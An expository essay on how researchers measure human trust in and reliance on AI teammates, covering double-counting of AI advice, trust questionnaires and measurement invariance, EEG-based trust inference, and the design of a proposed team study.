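Counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a fracture is 50% likely, then sees a faint line on the X-ray that raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. An AI flags the same line. This adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 70%. But if the radiologist treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence of equal strength, the odds become 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

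Now suppose the patient feels no pain, which is four times as likely without a fracture as with one. The correct probability of a fracture falls to 37%, but the radiologist who counted the line twice arrives at 58%. Because of the AI's opinion, the radiologist now thinks the bone is probably broken when it probably isn't, and may still believe the AI helped.

If three teammates consult the same AI separately and then find that they agree, they may treat this as three independent judgements, even though much of their agreement comes from the AI.

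The MIT researchers suggest that an AI's interface could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the user to look for other information when double-counting is likely. Their framework also shows how trusting the AI too much or too little can lower a team's accuracy, but not how often this happens in real teams.

### Would feedback correct the error?

If people go wrong because they lack a comparison, giving them one should help. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues that did this with an automated aid. People tended to assume the aid was trustworthy before they had used it, but afterwards they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. This underuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own.

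Experience alone had made people's reliance on the aid worse, perhaps because they noticed its errors more readily than their own. If so, the running comparison would have corrected that imbalance. The comparison worked even when people couldn't see the aid's individual decisions.

These experiments are good evidence that feedback can stop people from neglecting a useful aid, but weaker evidence that it would correct the developers' excessive optimism about a tool that was slowing them down. Feedback also has to let people compare results with and without the AI. In the example at the start of this section, the members would need to see the human-only teams' scores of 52, 62 and 70 beside their own.

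People may not act on what they see, either. Most of the ratings that Biswas and colleagues analysed stayed the same after feedback.

People who judge an AI's reliability correctly won't necessarily get better results with it. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people the AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust in it, but better calibration did not guarantee that the person and the AI performed better together.

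To see why, imagine an AI that handles 100 cases. It is confident about 60 of them and gets 57 right. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 24 right, for a total of 81. A perfectly calibrated person follows it on the first 60 and decides the other 40 alone. If the person gets 32 of those right, the total rises to 89. But if those cases are just as hard for the person, who also gets 24 right, the total stays at 81. Calibration helps people decide when to step in, but stepping in raises the total only if they have knowledge or skill that the AI lacks.

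An easier remedy is to warn people that they tend to overestimate AI's benefits. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have become more accurate or they may have overcorrected. People can't tell which from a warning alone, because it gives them a reason to doubt their estimate without providing a better one.

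An organisation that wants to measure the AI's effect on team results has to have some comparable work done without the AI, preferably chosen at random. It should also count the time colleagues spend checking and fixing the AI's work. One team's records will rarely be enough, so the organisation would need to pool results from many teams.

Comparing work done with and without AI is becoming harder. One developer in METR's second experiment finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and another said that "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old way. People who expect the most from AI are the least willing to work without it, so the comparison tends to miss them. METR thinks that shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would persuade more of them to take part.

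## How far can questionnaire answers be compared with behaviour and results?

Suppose a company finds in a fair comparison that its AI teammate raises its teams' output by 10%, and staff rate their trust in the AI at 4 out of 5 on average. The company can't tell from these two numbers whether staff trust the AI too much, because the trust rating isn't an estimate of output or of anything else the company has measured. Researchers can still check whether trust and results rise and fall together, but their findings depend on the questions they ask and how they pair the answers with the results.

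### What the questionnaires ask

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found thirty ways of measuring trust in automated systems (*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, 2021). The most common is a questionnaire that researchers write for their own study, often with a single question about how much people trust the system. A single question is easy to repeat during a task, but people may understand it in different ways, and few researchers check whether they do.

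The most widely used published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. Some items concern trust, such as whether the system is reliable and has integrity. Others concern distrust, such as whether it is deceptive or likely to cause harm. Researchers can report trust and distrust separately, or reverse the distrust answers and combine everything into one score. An honest AI that often makes mistakes can get the same combined score as an accurate one that people suspect of deceiving them.

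Kohn and colleagues use a 1995 model of trust in organisations to identify what each instrument measures. Like Lee and See's account, the model separates trust from the beliefs behind it and from the behaviour that follows. The beliefs concern someone's ability, integrity and benevolence, and trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to that person. Jian's checklist mixes the beliefs with trust itself, even though someone may think an AI is very capable and still not want to depend on it.

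| Instrument | Items | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own questions | often 1 | Overall trust |
| Jian checklist | 12 | Reliability, integrity, deception, harm, overall trust |
| Human-Computer Trust questionnaire | 25 | Understandability, competence, reliability, personal attachment, faith |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test | 9 | How well people understand the system, and how well it performs |
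| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | 14 | How good a partner is at working together |
| Teaming Perception Scale | 9 | The sense of being a team, and what each side contributed |

Attig and colleagues developed the last two scales and tested them on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based AI and with an AI that had learned the game by trial and error. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, but only for cooperativity, because a route planner doesn't do enough by itself for people to feel they are in a team with it.

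The Hanabi players answered on a scale from 1 to 6:

| | Human | Rule-based AI | Learned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution and support | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Three of these ratings were much lower for the learned AI, but players rated their own contribution just as highly whichever partner they had. The last three rows make up the Teaming Perception Scale. Its total for the learned AI was 3.3, which overstates how well the players thought of the partnership because it includes their high ratings of their own contribution.

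The scales also differ in reliability, meaning how consistent their measurements are. Cronbach's alpha, the reliability estimate that Nixon and colleagues also used, was between 0.90 and 0.96 for cooperativity, but between 0.37 and 0.78 for people's own contribution. In the card game, answers to the three items on people's own contribution were barely consistent with one another. The game forces everyone to cooperate, so people may have had little basis for judging how far they had put the shared goal first.

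*Trust in automated vehicles* describes validity as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Answers can be reliable without being valid. For example, someone who gives an AI 4 out of 5 every week is consistent, but may have stopped thinking about the question. The cooperativity scale passed one test of validity by distinguishing good partners from poor ones. Attig and colleagues write that it still needs to be compared with task performance, error rates and how often people follow an AI's suggestions.

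### The same question about a person and a machine

Researchers who want to compare an AI with a human teammate usually take a questionnaire written for one and use it for both, but some items don't suit the other. In a standard item on trust between colleagues, people rate whether they can talk freely about their difficulties and know that the others "will want to listen". Someone might trust an AI completely with the work and still disagree with this item, because they don't think an AI wants anything. Items written for AI can also fit people badly. In one of the cooperativity items, people rate whether their partner could communicate its status, which is an odd question about a human colleague.

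*My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) asked 127 participants to imagine being on a publishing company's team that was planning an author's book tour. In the scenario, the team's data analyst left, and the replacement was either a human or an AI with the same professional profile. Participants rated the newcomer from 1 to 5 on items written to assess people.

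| | Human newcomer | AI newcomer | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.02 | 3.75 | 0.011 |
| Cognitive trust (confidence in its competence) | 4.28 | 4.24 | 0.767 |
| Affective trust (faith in its care and goodwill) | 4.02 | 3.58 | below 0.01 |

People may trust an AI colleague's competence as much as a human's but feel less of an emotional bond with it. That is the natural reading, but the affective gap could also come from the wording of the scale, which has three items, including the one about wanting to listen. If people answered that item 1.3 points lower for any AI, however much they trusted it, the average of the three would fall by 0.43 points, nearly all of the 0.44-point gap.

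A test of measurement invariance can detect this kind of problem. It treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

An item's loading is how strongly its answers rise with trust, and its intercept sets how high the answers are at a given level of trust. Researchers fit this model to the ratings of human and AI teammates together. They first allow each group its own loadings and intercepts, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts as well. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, the items work differently for the two kinds of teammate.

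Equal loadings are enough for comparing correlations, such as whether trust is as strongly correlated with reliance for AIs as for humans. Comparing averages, as in the table above, also requires equal intercepts. In the example, the item about listening has an intercept 1.3 points lower for an AI. Researchers could drop that item, or let its intercept differ and compare the groups on the other two items.

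Attig and colleagues used the same scales for human and AI partners, changing only the word for the partner. This helps comparison, but people may still interpret the same item differently for different partners. One of the original 15 cooperativity items asked whether the partner had realised that the two players had different approaches. Answers correlated fairly well with the rest of the scale for the learned AI (0.56), but poorly for the human partner (0.32) and the rule-based AI (0.28). The researchers dropped that item. However, they fitted a separate model to each group of ratings and did not test whether the remaining 14 items measure cooperativity in the same way for each partner (measurement invariance).

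Even a successful test can't rule out that people apply an easier standard to machines. If they raise every answer by half a point because the AI was good "for a computer", this will appear in the model as half a point more trust. The same can happen over time. By the fifth session, people may have a clearer idea of what a good AI teammate does, so a 4 may mean something different from a 4 in the first session. Interviews, or asking people to rate the same short recording of an AI at the start and end of the study, could help show whether their standards have changed.

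### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Georganta and Ulfert also asked their participants what the team should do in two situations, one of which was sharing out the tasks for the book tour. Each option stood for low, medium or high trust. For example, leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high. Participants made about the same choices whether the newcomer was an AI or a human.

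Their choices also barely correlated with the trust they reported (−0.12 for trustworthiness, −0.07 for cognitive trust and −0.10 for affective trust). With 127 people, these results are compatible with true correlations of up to about 0.1, but not with a strong positive relation.

This is weak evidence that trust doesn't affect behaviour, because the choices are a poor measure of trust in the newcomer. Someone may ask a supervisor to share out the work because it's quicker, and deciding together shows trust in the whole team. Most participants chose low-trust options (the average was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4), which left little variation for trust to explain. The choices also had no real consequences, because the team and the book tour were imaginary.

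As a rough benchmark, *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* cites two reviews of how well people's stated attitudes predict their behaviour. Correlations were rarely above 0.30 in one review and averaged 0.38 in the other. A correlation of 0.38 means that the attitude accounts for about 14% of the differences in behaviour. If trust in AI works like other attitudes, a manager who knows how much each employee trusts the AI will still often be wrong about who relies on it.

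Trust ratings can fail to match how much people rely on an AI partly because people compare the AI with themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe a pair of questions by Lee and Moray, one on trust in an automatic controller and one on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. The idea is that operators use the controller when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. An expert who gives the AI 7 out of 10 and herself 9 would then do the work herself, while a beginner who gives the AI 5 and himself 3 would hand it over. In a team of such people, those who trust the AI more would rely on it less, though each is behaving sensibly. Asking about self-confidence as well takes little effort and would explain much of the mismatch.

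Reliance is also hard to measure. Many studies count how often people agree with an AI, but that count includes cases where they reached the same answer independently. If a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the questions even if the person never sees the AI's answers. It is better to record the person's own answer first, then count how often they switch when the AI disagrees.

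### How measurement error hides a relation

If a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour both contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the true one. The formula is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

where reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). Suppose trust and reliance have a true correlation of 0.50, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.60. The observed correlation will then be

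0.50 × √(0.64 × 0.60) = 0.50 × 0.62 = 0.31

Researchers who see a correlation of 0.31 may conclude that trust accounts for about 10% of the differences in reliance, when the true figure is 25%. They will also need about 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.50.

A more consistent questionnaire would raise the observed correlation, but only to a limited extent. In the example, using a scale as reliable as the one for cooperativity (0.94) would raise the correlation to 0.38. Using the scale for people's own contribution, at its lowest reliability (0.37), would reduce it to 0.24.

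In 2020, the psychologists Dang, King and Inzlicht argued that behavioural tasks have problems of their own as measures of individuals. *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking* summarises their argument that researchers mostly designed these tasks to produce strong effects within each person and to keep differences between people small. Tasks designed this way are ideal for testing whether people rely less on an AI after it fails, but bad for finding out who relies on it most.

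The reason is that reliability is the share of the observed differences between people that is real:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

When a task makes people behave alike, chance accounts for more of the measured differences between them. For example, if people follow an AI's advice 75% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then a measure based on 10 decisions per person has a reliability of only about 0.36. With 40 decisions, it is about 0.69. Many experiments on AI advice include enough decisions to compare two conditions but not enough to rank the participants.

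Studies of other traits have found that questionnaires and behavioural tasks can give different results. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a large preregistered study in which behavioural measures of impulsivity gave less consistent results on retesting than questionnaires did. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted school outcomes better than a task did. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* reports an average correlation of only about 0.10 between self-control questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure a closely related ability.

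Besides noise, such low figures may reflect differences in what questionnaires and tasks measure. Questionnaire answers describe what someone usually does, while a task records what they did on one occasion, often when they were trying their hardest. An employee may truthfully report that she normally checks the AI's work but skip the checks in an experiment because she wants to finish. *Same same, but different* adds, again following Dang and colleagues, that performing a task and reflecting on one's performance involve different mental processes.

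Measurement error cannot fully explain the result in the study of the imaginary publishing team either. The cognitive trust scale had a reliability of about 0.85. The reliability of the choices would have to be as low as about 0.10 for a true correlation of 0.38 to shrink to 0.11, the highest value compatible with the result. The choices more likely measured something else.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This is reasonable if the errors are random and unrelated. But when the same person rates both the AI and the team's success at the end of a session, a good mood will raise both ratings and make the correlation too high. Dividing by the square root would then raise it further.

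### Inferring trust from the body

Questionnaires interrupt the work, and people may not know or admit how they feel. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer trust from physical signals. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people looked for troop movements in satellite data with a simulated autonomous system. Sensors recorded their brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and eye movements, and the computer logged their clicks. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and they rated their trust in the system on a slider. Four sessions on different days produced 2,304 ratings.

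The researchers fitted a statistical model to five-sixths of the trials and used it to predict the ratings in the rest. It accounted for 64% of the variation in those ratings, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a strong result for ratings given less than a minute apart, and the model's predictions often rose and fell with the ratings within a trial.

It is less clear how much the bodily signals contributed. For every prediction, the model had been trained on other trials by the same person, on the same day, with the same system. It also had personality scores and other background information, which could help it tell 12 people apart. If one person always rates the system at about 0.9 and another at about 0.3, telling them apart is enough to predict their ratings well. The model's inputs even included people's own answers to a question about how much they had relied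 on the system. A useful comparison would be a model that uses no sensors and predicts each person's average for the day. Rindfuss and colleagues have not yet tested their model on new people.

Two smaller studies used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed either 90% or 30% of its blocks correctly. They reported their trust by moving a slider whenever they wanted. For most students, measures of how activity in different brain regions varied together predicted the slider ratings better than signal strength did.

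*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the spacecraft experiment, studied ten people on a satellite task. Its model allowed trust to develop over time and predicted people's slider ratings of trust more closely than two simpler models did. However, in the published test, the model's estimate of trust at a given moment could draw on brain recordings from later in the trial. That is fine for analysing an experiment, but an AI responding to a teammate's trust during the work would not have those later recordings.

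In all three studies, the researchers trained the models on people's slider ratings. If people overstate their trust to be polite, the models will learn to predict the overstated ratings. Such models can estimate trust between questions, which is useful when a pilot or a surgeon can't stop to answer. They can't show whether people's answers match what they feel, because the researchers treated those answers as the truth.

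The signals may also reflect something other than trust. Kohn and colleagues note that sweating and a faster heartbeat can be signs of perceived risk. In these experiments, trust changed largely because the system made mistakes, which also surprise people and make them pay attention. A model could therefore predict the slider well by detecting surprise instead of trust. To separate the two, researchers could surprise people with something unrelated to the system's competence, such as a sudden change of task, and check whether the model wrongly predicts a loss of trust.

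Bales and colleagues built a separate model for each person and do not claim that a trust score of 0.7 means the same for one person as for another, which also makes it harder to compare teams. Their method may show that an operator's trust is falling, but not that operators trust an AI less than they would a human.

A more demanding test would be whether a model trained on the slider ratings predicts a person's next decision to override the AI better than their last slider rating does. If it did, the signals would contain information about reliance that the ratings miss.

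### Pairing ratings with results

Even with good measures, researchers commonly make the mistake of treating each member's rating as independent evidence about the team's score. Suppose each person in 20 three-person teams rates their team's AI, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.31 with the team scores. If researchers analyse these as 60 independent data points, the result looks statistically significant (P = 0.016). But there are only 20 scores, each counted three times. If the teams' average ratings also have a correlation of 0.31 with their scores, the correct P value is 0.18, which is not significant.

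Averaging answers across a team can also hide differences between members. A team average of 4 can come from three people who each answered 4 or from answers of 5, 5 and 2, and in the second team one member may be quietly redoing the AI's work. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, distinguish trust in one teammate from trust in the team as a whole, which they treat as shared by its members. Members can trust the AI but not the team, for instance if they doubt each other. A team's performance score depends on everyone, so there is no particular reason to expect it to follow trust in any one member.

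Researchers also sometimes compare a change in one measure with the level of another. For example, "Trust rose, but the team did worse than human-only teams" combines a change in trust ratings with a difference in scores at one time. Both parts can be true of a team that is improving quickly and whose members have noticed. To claim that opinion and performance diverged, researchers have to compare the change in ratings with the change in the score gap between the team and human-only teams.

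Changes are harder to measure than levels, however. Suppose a trust rating has a reliability of 0.80 in each of two sessions, and the two sessions' ratings have a correlation of 0.60. If the ratings vary equally in both sessions, the reliability of the change is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

If the measured changes in trust and in score each have a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.50 between the two changes will appear as 0.25. A small study's failure to find a relation between rising trust and rising scores is therefore only weak evidence that they are unrelated.

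The relation between trust and score across teams can even be the opposite of the relation within each team. In this invented example, three teams work with an AI for three sessions. Each cell shows the team's trust in the AI out of 10, followed by its score.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 6, 40 | 7, 42 | 8, 44 |
| Team B | 5, 50 | 6, 52 | 7, 54 |
| Team C | 4, 60 | 5, 62 | 6, 64 |

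Trust and score rise together within every team, but teams with more trust have lower scores, perhaps because weaker teams need the AI more. Pooling all nine pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −0.55, which might suggest that trust harms performance. A team needs the relation within teams to tell whether its own rising trust is a good sign, while a company deciding which teams to worry about needs the relation across teams.

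As with ratings of leadership, people should answer the questionnaire before they learn the team's result, although they may still be able to tell how the work is going.

### A study that would avoid these faults

The experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?* provide much of the data needed to compare questionnaire answers with behaviour and results. In the first, pairs of people designed a fitness app over text chat. Each partner had information that the other lacked, and every decision had one correct option, so the researchers could score the result without relying on anyone's opinion. They told randomly chosen pairs that one partner was an AI, but a human participant always played that role. The person in that role learned the same rules for writing messages in both conditions. Everyone rated their partner before the task, halfway through and at the end.

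In the first experiment, people trusted a partner presented as an AI less than a human partner, mainly because they thought it less trustworthy. In the second, with 106 teams of three, the researchers found no such difference. Each experiment took place in one sitting and no real AI took part, so neither can show how opinions of a working AI compare with results over several weeks.

A better study could use teams of three and a real AI. Everyone would first attend training in groups of three. A random draw would then decide whether each group stayed as it was or had one randomly chosen member replaced by the AI. Holding the draw after training would keep early dropouts from making the two kinds of team differ, as they may have in the spacecraft experiment. If each person has a 10% chance of dropping out, 19% of pairs will lose at least one member, compared with 27% of groups of three. Teams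 that lost someone after the draw would stay in the analysis if they still had a score.

The teams would meet once a week for five weeks. At each meeting they would make 12 scored decisions about a new product, similar in difficulty to the others. The order of the products would vary from team to team. Everyone would keep the same role, so that a person in the third seat had as much practice as the AI.

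Before each discussion, members would privately choose an option. The researchers could count how often people switched when the teammate in the third seat recommended a different one. Over 60 decisions, this count should give a fairly reliable measure of reliance, and it would work the same way for a human and an AI.

After each session, the other two members would rate the teammate in the third seat, whether AI or human, using the same items on trust, helpfulness and leadership. The items would not assume anything about what the teammate wants or how its software works. With 100 teams of each kind, this would give 200 ratings of AI teammates and 200 of human teammates each week, enough for a basic test of whether a short questionnaire measures the same things for both (measurement invariance).

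Members would also estimate how many of the 12 decisions the team got right, and how many it would have got right without the teammate in the third seat. Comparing the first estimate with the team's actual score, which is in the same unit, would show how well members judge the team. To check the second, the study would need a third group of teams, in which two people work with the third seat empty.

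One hundred teams of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations in the score. If a team's scores in two sessions have a correlation of 0.50, the same number would also be enough to detect a gap that grows by 0.4 standard deviations between the first session and the last. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 400 teams of each kind. In their experiment with pairs, Georganta and Ulfert recruited 698 people and could use the data of 494. With similar losses, a study would have to start with about 140 teams of each kind to end up with 100.

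The researchers would keep all scores secret until the last questionnaire so that the first week's result doesn't affect the second week's ratings. This would make the task less like ordinary work, where people usually hear how they did.
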